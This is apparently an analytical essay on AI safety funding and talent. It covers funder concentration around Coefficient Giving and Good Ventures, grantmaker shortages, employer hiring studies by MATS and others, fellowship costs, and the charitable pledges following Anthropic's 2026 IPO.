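An organisation can run out of money in a well-funded field if the largest funder won't support it. Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (December 2024) estimated that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, on Coefficient Giving's advice. Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be sentient, outreach to high-school students,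 and groups linked to the rationality community, such as MIRI and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong.

Other groups missed out for different reasons. Foundations can't contribute to political campaigns, and many think tanks outside the US didn't want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Coefficient Giving was also so short of staff that it could easily overlook new organisations needing less than $250,000.

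Todd guessed that many of the excluded groups could reach only about 25% of the available philanthropic money. After helping to choose the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 grants, Todd estimated that these groups faced a funding bar (the least benefit per dollar that a funder will accept) 1.5 to 3 times higher than Coefficient Giving's. Suppose Coefficient Giving's bar is 1 and the bar elsewhere is 2. A technical group that scores 1.1 gets a grant, while a think tank that would score 1.8 goes unfunded for lack of money if Good Ventures has ruled out its kind of work.

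The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks part-time recommenders to assess applications, partly so that Jaan Tallinn doesn't have to choose the grants himself. In the round Todd described, it planned to give $5 million to $15 million. It gave more than $19 million, and funding gaps still remained.

Another recommender, Zvi Mowshowitz, saw the applicants improve over several years. He writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, but found an abundance in 2024 and even more in 2025, when many organisations were growing beyond what the fund could support. This is one person's judgement, formed under severe time pressure, but comparing three rounds of the same fund is better than comparing different funders' impressions. The fund's total fell from $41 million in 2024 to $35 million in 2025, so if the applications really were better, the fund must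 have become more selective.

Small grants became scarcer too. Until 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year, worth $5 million to $6 million in total. The public database shows only 20 grants worth $1.2 million in 2025, the year Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled. Someone who needed six months' salary could therefore have found it harder to get in 2025 than in 2023. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, later took over much of this funding. By November 2026, it had made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000.

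By contrast, groups that Good Ventures was willing to support could grow very fast. Todd had thought Good Ventures was probably underfunding technical nonprofits such as FAR.AI. Just over a year later, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced that the group had raised more than $30 million in 2025, would grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the next year, and planned to train at least 20 fellows a year.

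FAR.AI named five principal supporters and described its funding as diversified. But Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026), which copies an entry in Coefficient Giving's database, records a single grant of $28.7 million in September 2025. If that grant is part of the $30 million, one funder supplied nearly all of it. Todd had noted that groups eligible for Good Ventures' money often relied on it for about 80% of their funding.

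### What an outside donor could add

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving said it could typically recommend AI safety grants to outside donors that were 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant in the area, meaning the least valuable one Good Ventures would still make. Todd's range for the funding bar is similar. The simplest explanation for both is that good projects lay outside Good Ventures' scope.

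Coefficient Giving gave other reasons. A European policy group gains credibility from European donors, and a conservative one from conservative donors. Some organisations also limit the share of their budget that comes from Good Ventures. If the limit is half, each dollar from another donor lets the organisation accept another dollar from Good Ventures. Independent donors can also correct a large funder's mistakes. Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to expand its technical grants and was glad that a smaller fund had supported some technical work in the meantime.

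Coefficient Giving's remaining reason was that AI safety as a whole received too little money for the size of the risk. That may be true, but it can't explain the multiplier, because it would make Good Ventures' money more valuable too. The informal matching is also worth less than it seems if Good Ventures would have spent its dollar on something nearly as good. The direction of the claim is believable, but the range of 2 to 5 is a guess. Coefficient Giving had unusually good information, but it offered no calculation and was trying to attract donors.

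The advice was for people giving at least $250,000 a year, so our engineer with $200,000 falls slightly below the threshold. Todd suggested that smaller donors instead find promising new organisations, fund their first few months and then introduce them to Coefficient Giving. The engineer can do this only if she can recognise a good project that professional grantmakers haven't seen. Mowshowitz similarly told donors to favour people whose work they know directly. Projects that look good to everyone have probably already found funding.

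By 2026, the field had more large donors but still depended heavily on Dustin Moskovitz's fortune. Coefficient Giving, which he funds, accounted for about 72% of the bulletin's total in 2025, and its share should fall to about 54% in 2026 if every funder meets its forecast. But in 2026 Moskovitz also became the Survival and Flourishing Fund's second donor, and paid for $29 million of the $63 million it recommended in its main round. An organisation with grants from both funders may therefore depend on his money for both.

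### Did a lack of staff limit spending?

The best evidence that a shortage of grantmakers limited funding comes from Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team. Mendel (2025), in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, reported that the team had tripled its headcount in a year and made about three times as many grants. Its funding to grantees rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and the team thought the impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If the team had already been funding every good project in 2024, the extra grants would probably have been worse.

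The team changed more than its headcount, though. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), which gives final figures of $46 million and $157 million, also credits a detailed public request for proposals and a quicker approval process. Better AI systems had made safety experiments more productive, and more qualified researchers were interested in the subject. If the number of good projects tripled in 2025, the team could have tripled its grants at the same quality even if it had funded every good project the year before.

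The judgement about impact is also weak evidence. The team rated its own grants, mostly before the research could have produced results, and Mendel made the claim in a post encouraging people to apply for jobs there. An outside review of a random sample of the 2024 and 2025 grants would be much more convincing.

Peter Favaloro, another technical grantmaker at the same organisation, agreed that a staff shortage had held back its grants. But when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund.

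Both accounts can be true if grantmakers help to create the projects they fund. Mendel described a researcher, Jason Gross, who asked for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. After several conversations about larger plans, Mendel gave Gross and a colleague $1 million. They then founded Theorem, a company that develops mathematical methods for checking that software is correct, and said they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. A search for finished proposals would not have found Theorem. Theorem is a hand-picked success, and raising money from investors doesn't show that it has made AI safer. But the example explains why another grantmaker could be useful even when few good applications are waiting.

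The amount of money a team gives away depends on more than its number of staff. Mendel's team had three people investigating grants, or about $52 million each in 2025. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports that Coefficient Giving's field-building team had 11 staff and gave away over $150 million, or about $14 million each. Finding and judging many small programmes takes more time per dollar than renewing a grant to a large research group.

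Coefficient Giving made use of this difference in 2026. It encouraged its best grantees to ask for more, and that year it made most of the grants over $20 million it had ever made for catastrophic risks. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and over $70 million for two years' work by Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy. A typical grant now needed approval from only one person besides its investigator, and one $10 million grant took 12 days from the first conversation.

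A shortage of grantmakers limits how many unfamiliar people and small projects a funder can consider, and how carefully, but it doesn't put a firm limit on how many dollars the funder can commit. In March 2026, the funder's CEO warned in a letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time helping to create new organisations instead. By September, the funder expected to commit over $1 billion and still named staff time as the main limit on its impact.

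Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually left millions of dollars unspent for another year. The writer Scott Alexander challenged this explanation in the comments, naming five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary recommenders direct millions to such groups after a month or two of part-time work. Alexander argued that if they do this well, Coefficient Giving should be able to as well.

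Muehlhauser replied that an organisation could perform well and still have a funding gap. It might want money from other funders, or its next project might fall below Coefficient Giving's bar. It might have found a use for more money shortly after its last grant, or still be waiting for someone to investigate its request. Only the last two gaps come from a shortage of grantmakers. In the other cases, more staff wouldn't help unless they found new donors or improved the project. Muehlhauser's stronger argument was that the new staff would spend most of their time working out which organisations the field lacked and recruiting founders for them, which the temporary recommenders don't do.

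### How many grantmakers there are, and who can do the job

Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker now at the Astralis Foundation, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026). He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar roles would raise it to perhaps 70 to 90. The staff numbers in the funder bulletin add up to about 140, but they include a share of operations and communications staff.

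Dividing the bulletin's total for 2025 by Hazell's estimate gives $9.5 million to $19 million per grantmaker. If the number of grantmakers stayed the same, the 2026 forecasts would raise this to between $31 million and $62 million. These figures suggest that each grantmaker has a lot of influence, but they don't prove that there are too few of them. The field had roughly 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, or 18 to 37 per grantmaker, and nobody knows the right ratio. Evidence that good projects are delayed or never start is more useful, but most of it comes from grantmakers.

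Hiring has been difficult. When Coefficient Giving offered Mendel a job, it had no other candidates left. Muehlhauser's team regularly hired fewer people than it planned, and it extended an application deadline in May 2026 because too few people had applied. People who can do the job can often do research instead, and safety staff at the largest AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year.

Alexander asked why funders couldn't hire some of the many bright young people who wanted such work. Hazell answered that funders mainly lacked people with perhaps six or more years' experience who could manage others and set strategy. Muehlhauser partly disagreed. He said several of his generalists had joined during or soon after their studies and directed large sums within 18 months, but that he could hire only a limited number of beginners without more managers. A commenter pointed out that everyone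 he named had been to Harvard or Oxford. In a reply collected under *What’s the case for hiring more grantmakers rather than lowering the rigorousness*, Hazell added that being bright and young wasn't enough.

80,000 Hours is stricter, saying it is hard to get hired without both professional experience and knowledge of AI safety. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a grantmaker who had started young defended young recruits, and so partly their own career. They argued that experienced researchers give up a lot of useful work to change jobs, and that experience of political advocacy teaches less than people expect because advocates rarely find out which of their actions worked.

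The two sides may be describing different jobs. Someone fresh from university can check a budget, call referees and assess a simple renewal. Persuading a senior scientist to start a $20 million institute requires technical judgement and a network, and mistakes are more serious. A manager also needs longer to review such a decision than to read a junior researcher's draft. Still, Longview grew from four AI grantmakers to ten in a year, so the limit on hiring is not fixed.

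Funders could also accept more mistakes. Mendel expected his team to lower its hiring standard slightly but feared that lowering it much further would do lasting harm. How much harm caution does depends on when AGI arrives. Leaving $30 million unspent for a year matters little if AGI is 25 years away, but a lot if it is only three years away. Later events may show whether funders were too cautious, but they were already under pressure to prepare for the fortunes expected from Anthropic.

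### Giving money away with fewer grantmakers

Funders can manage with fewer full-time staff by letting more people make grant decisions in their spare time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives around 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants. Lightcone Commons, a joint fund that Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, had 15 part-time evaluators and expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Like the FTX Future Fund's regrantors, these people may know about projects that a central office would miss.

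Adding part-time decision-makers creates work of its own, and somebody still has to settle disagreements and check grants for possible harm. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round recommended more than twice as much funding as the top of its original estimate. The head of the company that runs the fund admitted that the process had caused confusion, delays and complaints from some evaluators, and that some applications evaluators recommended went no further. The fund also withdrew a grant after learning of the recipient's public statements.

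Funders need less judgement at the start when they offer a prize, because they specify a result and pay whoever achieves it. The $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight drew 26 teams, which together spent over $100 million. The later Google Lunar X Prize ended without a winner. In AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has offered $5 million to $20 million for starting a system in which leading AI companies inspect one another for security risks.

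Prizes work best when people can agree in advance on what counts as success. They would suit a tool that has to pass a fixed test, but not research meant to find out which questions matter. Todd raised the same problem in 2015 as an objection to hiring uncommitted researchers. Competitors also have to pay their own costs until somebody wins, so a researcher without savings may need a grant anyway.

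Another approach is to share information between funders. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announced a public database of projects and a trial round of $1 million in small grants. The round received 581 applications, and reviewers endorsed 91 of them. It had money for only 33 grants, averaging about $30,000, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from it. Reviewers had already done much of the work of finding these projects. Our engineer's $200,000 could have funded six more of them at the average grant size.

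## 2024 to 2026: which people are scarce

AI safety employers also struggle to find people for roles other than grantmaking. By 2026, hundreds of people were applying for a single job in the field, yet some jobs stayed empty for months. Most of the evidence about why comes from interviews with employers, including two rounds by MATS.

### What employers told MATS

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. It sorted researchers into three types. Connectors link theory to experiment and create new research agendas. Iterators run experiments quickly, usually on an existing agenda, and use each result to choose the next experiment. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but are best at managing people and projects or explaining the work to others.

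| Employer | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical groups with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical groups with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The AI companies had long backlogs of experiments. Most small groups had formed around one Connector's idea, so they had little use for a second. Groups began to need managers badly at around 20 staff. Many interviewees said they wanted something like 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

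A commenter from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, objected that the team's most important vacancy was for managers. One of the study's authors replied that this didn't conflict with the study, because each manager allows a team to add five to ten more Iterators. The author roughly estimated that a manager accounts for about half of a team's output, and so is worth 2.5 to 5 employees, if the organisation couldn't have hired the team without that manager.

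For the study, MATS asked existing employers what they needed. This is a poor way to find out whether the field needs new organisations, because a Connector who could start a research group doesn't fill a vacancy at an existing one. One reader compared it to asking a company how many CEOs it wants. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about founders.

The second study, by John Teichman, is based on 23 interviews from late 2025 with AI companies, think tanks, nonprofits and government bodies, which MATS chose from its own knowledge of the field. It summarises impressions, gives almost no counts, and draws on only a few interviews about governance. MATS also trains people for these employers and asks for donations at the end of the report, so it has an interest in showing that training matters. But the main finding is unfavourable to MATS, which mostly produces junior researchers.

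According to that finding, a lack of senior mentors makes employers extremely selective. An organisation with no mentor to spare can't train a beginner, so it looks for someone who can choose good research questions and work alone from the start. It also can't risk hiring the wrong person. The most persuasive evidence is a recommendation from a well-known safety researcher who has worked with the candidate. Professors' references count for little, because professors praise all their students highly. A few larger organisations had enough people to supervise new staff but couldn't get permission to hire them because of internal bureaucracy.

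BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly reports that hiring managers wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared about AI risk. This adds only modest support, because BlueDot may have spoken to some of the same employers as MATS and recommends its own free course as the first step.

When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS said it hadn't formally checked. Its impression was that the three types were still useful but that employers had become more interested in Connectors.

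### How many people are arriving

McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), the newest full count of the field, estimates that AI safety had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers in 2025. This was up from 400 in 2022, growth of about 40% a year. The number in technical research doubled from 300 to 600, while other roles grew from 100 to 500. The total is probably too low, since a reader listed organisations that McAleese had never come across.

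Weronika Żurek found no reliable count for 2026 in her review of the evidence on hiring, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, but she expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships that year. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS is a little less selective. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers for summer 2026, or 5.7%. Far fewer people train for other jobs. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites an estimate of about 300 fellows in non-research programmes in 2026.

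MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety. If the fellows of 2026 did equally well, between 1,600 and 2,000 of them would be joining a field that had 1,100 people the year before, which is hard to believe. McAleese's count of the field may have missed a lot of people, and the total for fellows may count those who attend several programmes more than once. Most programmes also probably place a smaller share of their fellows than MATS does. Żurek thinks the average for all fellowships could well be below 80%, especially for short or remote ones.

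BlueDot's figures raise the same problem. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of the 7,000 people BlueDot has reached now work full-time in AI safety. That would be almost everyone in McAleese's count, so BlueDot probably uses a broader definition of the field.

Even with these doubts, the number of beginners has clearly grown faster than the number of people who can supervise them. If each mentor could supervise three juniors, as in the earlier example, 2,000 new researchers would need 667 mentors, which is more people than the whole technical field had in 2025, including juniors.

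### The scarce roles one by one

The evidence of a shortage is strongest for research managers, who plan projects, keep researchers on track and help them develop. Both MATS studies and Żurek's review point to one, as does the account Anthropic's interpretability team gave of its own hiring. A good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. MATS found in 2024 that people with management skills were plentiful outside the field, and that organisations often successfully hired people with these skills who had little background in AI safety. About 18 months later, on the podcast Into AI Safety, MATS's director Ryan Kidd still described Amplifiers as the "low hanging fruit" of field-building. The shortage had therefore lasted well over a year even though it should have been easy to fix, which suggests that employers weren't reaching these people or couldn't tell which ones were suitable.

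A shortage of policy staff with technical knowledge is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it. In MATS's 2025 interviews, employers said that many technically strong candidates didn't understand how governments work, such as which agencies exist or what regulators can do. People learn most of this by working in government. Żurek found almost no public information about what policy organisations need. The most thorough public study dated from 2023, and the newer data she used was unpublished. Some of the shortage is also local, because a job may require living in Washington or Brussels, holding the right citizenship or passing a security check, which can rule out qualified people in other countries.

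For senior operations staff, such as a head of operations or a chief of staff, Żurek relied on unpublished data and her own interviews with five people in such jobs. Employers want someone who is both experienced and committed to reducing AI risk, but they mostly find committed juniors or experienced people with no particular interest in the problem. How much this matters depends on the job. An accountant can do good work without knowing much about AI safety, but someone who runs a fellowship has to judge which applicants and projects are promising. According to 80,000 Hours, one round of a policy fellowship at the think tank IAPS drew thousands of applications, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run the fellowship.

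Żurek found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders. She guessed that people start at most a few dozen AI safety organisations a year, and she knew of no incubator that had published evidence of a shortage of good candidates. Still, there are reasons to expect a shortage, since founding an organisation is risky and in AI safety often brings no more pay or status than research does. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal, now at Coefficient Giving, argues that many of the people joining established safety organisations could do more good by founding field-building groups or joining them early. Her argument is about where able people would be most useful, so it would hold even if plenty of others wanted to be founders. MATS has acted on a similar view by adding a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026.

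Security specialists protect AI companies' models and systems from theft and attack. Żurek cites an analysis which found that nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on the 80,000 Hours job board required security skills. This shows that demand is high but not that the jobs are hard to fill, and the share may not be representative because 80,000 Hours chooses which jobs to list. Very few programmes train people for this work. Żurek was unsure how demand would change as AI systems become better at finding and fixing security flaws.

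### Why jobs stay empty when hundreds apply

One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post, according to *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), a study based on 25 interviews with employers and people trying to enter the field. Recruiters reported spending between 30 seconds and five minutes on each application. AI has made applications easier to submit and harder to judge. Some candidates' résumés matched the advertisement perfectly, but on a call they couldn't discuss the experience they claimed.

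Suppose 500 people apply for a job and ten of them could do it well (these numbers are invented). A quick look at their résumés lets through 80% of the suitable candidates and 10% of the others, leaving eight suitable people and 49 unsuitable ones. A work test then passes 70% of the suitable candidates and 10% of the rest. On average, 5.6 suitable people and 4.9 unsuitable ones remain, so even after two fairly good filters, each finalist has only about a 53% chance of being suitable.

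Whether that is good enough depends on what a mistake costs. Let a good hire be worth 1 and let a bad one cost *c*, mostly in a senior person's time. If *p* is the chance that the candidate is suitable, hiring is better than leaving the post empty when

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* > 0

which is the same as

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

An organisation with spare managers might put *c* at 0.5, so it should hire anyone with more than a 33% chance of being suitable. An organisation whose only mentor would lose months to a bad hire might put *c* at 3, which raises the threshold to 75%. It should turn down all its finalists, even though half of them would have been good. A lack of mentors can therefore leave a job empty even when hundreds of people want it.

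A recommendation from a trusted colleague changes the result. If 80% of suitable finalists but only 5% of unsuitable ones could get one, a finalist who has one is about 95% likely to be suitable. An equally able candidate who has never worked with anyone the employer knows can't offer that evidence. Fellowships help employers partly because they let a well-known researcher watch someone work for several months.

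Competition between employers makes the problem worse. 80,000 Hours notes that the few applicants who have what employers want tend to receive several offers, and that the best candidate is often much stronger than the next. Several organisations may therefore be interviewing the same few people.

Selection is also unreliable among candidates of similar quality. Lawrence Chan, who had also been a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, collected a senior researcher's ratings of how promising 60 junior researchers had seemed at first and how promising they seemed later. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. The senior researcher had initially rated one of the two strongest performers "below average". Programmes that accept 3% of applicants must be rejecting some people who would have done as well as those they accepted.

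### Are employers looking in too narrow a circle?

Many experienced people who have tried to join the field think that employers create part of the shortage. *New talent is coming to AI safety* includes 18 interviews with professionals who averaged 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law and government. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totalling eight hours. Another reached the final interview after weeks of tests and found that the interviewer hadn't seen their earlier work.

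Five people on the hiring side described questions about a candidate's values that measured familiarity with the community instead, such as which events the candidate had attended and whether they knew the right vocabulary. A reader with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. The reader pointed out that public health workers constantly design responses to new problems with too little information.

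Most of these interviewees came forward after reading an earlier article about the difficulty of getting in, so the sample probably overrepresents frustrated people. Some employers had also tried hiring outsiders and been disappointed. One found that candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously relevant background did very well. That is a good reason to rely on work trials, but not to screen people by which events they have attended.

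Commenters on Żurek's review had a similar argument with her. She had written that there were almost no groups of experienced field-builders outside AI safety and effective altruism. This astonished the commenters, because environmental, labour and civil-rights movements have employed people to recruit and organise for decades. Żurek answered that such people exist but that employers have no obvious place to look for them. She describes the difficulty fairly, but an organisation that has left a job empty for months could reasonably spend a few weeks searching.

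Few programmes are designed to bring in such people. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) found nothing closer to an entry route for mid-career professionals than a workshop that apparently hadn't run before and might not run again.

The objection is strongest for operations and management, where MATS itself found plenty of suitable people outside the field. It is weaker for Connectors, because people mainly learn to reason about AI safety by spending a long time doing it. Even for managers, knowing a little about the field helps, but someone who has managed for 15 years can learn about AI safety much faster than a beginner can gain that experience.

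### What automation does to hiring

AI systems can now write much of the code that junior researchers and engineers used to write, and MATS's interviewees reported that this made it harder for beginners to contribute. They said experienced engineers got more out of the tools because they could see when the AI had designed something badly and tell it what to change. Juniors often accepted what the AI produced, and somebody later had to rewrite it.

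An example shows why this raises the demand for judgement. Suppose a senior researcher takes four days to design and check an experiment, and a junior takes 16 days to code and run it. One senior can then keep four juniors busy. If AI cuts the junior's part to two days, one junior can keep up with two seniors. But each experiment still takes four days of a senior's time, so the group saves money but doesn't complete more experiments. To run more, it needs another person who can design and check them.

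Employers expected to need fewer junior staff for technical execution within two to five years. In late 2025 they still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years because AI would do more of the routine experiments. The reasoning is sound, but they would have trouble predicting how soon AI will also be able to choose good experiments. In 2024, MATS's interviewees disagreed about what they would need in future.

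The change affects some AI company jobs less, because fellowships couldn't prepare people for them anyway. A researcher may find a way to make a model refuse harmful requests, but someone else has to build it into the product without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. That takes experience with the company's systems, so companies tend to fill these jobs with engineers they already employ.

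One commenter on Bergal's article thought perhaps half the people starting in AI safety over the next year would never catch up with AI as researchers. Another replied that most people in the field have influence through other work, such as explaining the risks or helping governments and companies coordinate. Most current fellowships train researchers, but if the first commenter is right, programmes should choose more people for this other work.

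### What it costs to recruit someone

MATS (2026) offers each fellow in its ten-week autumn 2026 programme $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing. That comes to about $30,000 per fellow, not counting housing, meals, travel and staff. If 80% of fellows go on to work in AI safety, each placement costs at least $37,500.

The cost of adding someone to the field is higher, because some of those people would have joined anyway. Each additional person costs $75,000 if half would have joined anyway, and $375,000 if only one in ten joined because of the programme. 80,000 Hours assumes one in ten, for illustration, when it credits BlueDot with nearly 100 extra careers. That share is a guess, and most estimates of recruiting costs depend on a similar one.

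Programmes have done little to replace these guesses with data. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 of them. None had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who hadn't taken part, and only one had published its full cost per outcome. AI Safety Camp has one of the smallest budgets, at $60,000 to $300,000 a year, but was the only programme to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. The assessors estimated that 5% to 10% of participants became researchers who wouldn't otherwise have joined the field, at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher. They warned that people who seemed to benefit may not have needed the camp, because it attracted people who were already interested. After reading the audit, another programme, ML4Good, published its costs and promised to add a comparison group.

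MATS has published more than most. In its 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the programme. Fewer than half of alumni replied, and those who had done well were probably more likely to do so. Thomas-Walters noted that 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend, and took this as a sign that they were keen enough to find their own way into the field. But someone willing to go without the stipend might still have had no other way to work with an experienced mentor.

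Averages may also miss the most valuable results. One respondent to MATS's survey wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, wouldn't exist without the programme. If that is right, that outcome may have mattered more than dozens of ordinary placements.

In a 2023 survey, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had shaped their careers. Sixty percent named a field-building project that Coefficient Giving funded as one of their four main influences. Respondents named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%). Bergal acknowledges that some respondents came from the organisations being assessed and that all of them knew who was asking. The results mostly describe people who got involved between 2020 and 2022. They make it hard to believe that recruiting has no effect, but some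 respondents might have entered the field without the influences they named.

Even if a programme did bring someone in, the field gains little when an equally good person would have taken the same job. Thomas-Walters found no programme that had published evidence on this. The gain is probably small for a junior research post with many strong applicants, but it is much larger for a head of operations whose employer had been searching for months. For the same reason, spending the engineer's $200,000 on stipends and computing for six more MATS fellows could do less for the field than recruiting one good research manager.

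Thomas-Walters proposed an inexpensive way to measure the first effect. Programmes already score their applicants, and those just above and just below the cut-off are probably about equally able. A researcher could compare how many from each group work in AI safety 18 months later. Most programmes are too small for a clear result, so they would have to pool their data. The method also can't measure what a programme does for its best participants, who score far above the cut-off. A commenter who had worked with ML4Good said it ran its courses mainly for the top three people in each group. Another commenter raised a similar concern about exceptional participants, and Thomas-Walters replied that such people were also the most likely to have found work in the field without a fellowship.

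Kidd rejected a different proposal, to admit some MATS applicants at random. He argued that the mentors are volunteers who expect to work with the best candidates, that good mentors are much rarer than good fellows, and that the field may have only a few years before AGI. But comparing past applicants wouldn't take mentors' time or change who gets in. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had made several detailed, unpublished assessments of MATS, so the main funder may know more than everyone else.

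Estimates of how long new recruits take to become useful vary mainly because people start from different points. Bergal has often seen people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. MATS found in 2024 that skilled engineers and scientists from outside the field could need six months or more of training to work as Iterators. It also wrote that most people need years to develop the necessary skills, which is why it prefers applicants who are already "90 percent of the way there". Kidd expects the MATS programme's most important results, such as new organisations and field-defining research, to come 6 to 18 months after it ends. Someone who applied in June 2026 for the autumn programme would finish in December, so those results would come between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

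## 2025 to 2026: Anthropic's fortunes and the case for giving early

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering (IPO) that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its founders and many of its employees had already pledged to give away much of their stock. At the offer price, their pledges and the company's own were worth almost $250 billion, over 130 times what the main AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. Very little of this money can reach a charity before spring 2027, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Donors have had to decide whether to give before it arrives, and organisations how far to prepare for it.

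### The promises

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values the pledged shares at $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. The company has also put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of its stock, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

The third source is the employees. About half of them take part in a donation programme (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The company adds three shares for every share that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share from a newer employee. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion at $95 a share, to which the company would add about $53 billion. The table scales both figures down to the offer price.

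| Promise | Value at $83 a share | When it can move |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | By November 2027, some perhaps from May |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable |
| Employees' pledged shares | about $20 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Company's match | about $46 billion | With the employees' gifts |

The dates come from lockups, agreements that stop insiders from selling shares for a time after a company goes public. Most shareholders are locked up for up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, and the founders for up to 365 days. Either lockup could end early after the company reports certain quarterly results.

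The founders' pledge is the largest promise and the least certain. Anthropic's IPO filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the timing or the recipients. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a founder could give away 98% of their stake and still help decide how the founders' controlling share votes, which removes one common reason for delay, the need to keep shares to keep control. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom Pollard interviewed, expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones, but finds that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes.

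All these values depend on one share price. The shares closed their first day at $97.17 and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November. Fortune reported that the stock dropped below the offer price within a week of going public and stood about 45% above it by 4 December. At that price, the founders' pledge was worth about $160 billion. Over those two weeks, the pledge's value changed by more than 25 times what the main AI safety funders expected to give in all of 2026.

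### How much might go to AI safety

The Public Benefit Fund will probably add little to AI safety funding. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic intends to keep its safety research inside the company and use the fund for other kinds of giving. The only use it has named is dealing with AI's effects on jobs. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is a company, so unlike a foundation it has no minimum yearly payout and doesn't have to publish tax returns, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). Anthropic has said it will report on the fund's activities.

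That leaves the founders and the employees. If a tenth of the employees' $66 billion, including the match, went to AI safety over ten years, it would come to $660 million a year, more than the main funders gave in 2025. If a fiftieth went to AI safety over twenty years, it would come to $66 million a year, which is small compared with Coefficient Giving's grants. Both sets of assumptions are invented, but nothing published so far rules out either.

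The money may reach charities slowly, because many employees will use donor-advised funds. A donor puts shares into such a fund, gets the tax deduction immediately and chooses the charities later, with no legal deadline.

Charities working on other causes are also asking for the money, and some have already received it. Fore (2026) reported in *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* that AI workers gave that sum in July 2026 to improve the lives of farm animals, after a popular technology podcast discussed the subject. That month, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for global health. Pollard found a wild animal charity that had been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees.

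The first reports of giving after Anthropic went public had little to do with AI safety. On 20 November, the US Treasury secretary said that at least one of the founders would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. Earlier that month, Anthropic had pledged $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco area, and the first $500,000 went to recipients such as a food bank and a homeless shelter. These gifts are poor evidence of how Anthropic's employees will eventually give, since most employees can't yet give away their shares.

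### The OpenAI Foundation

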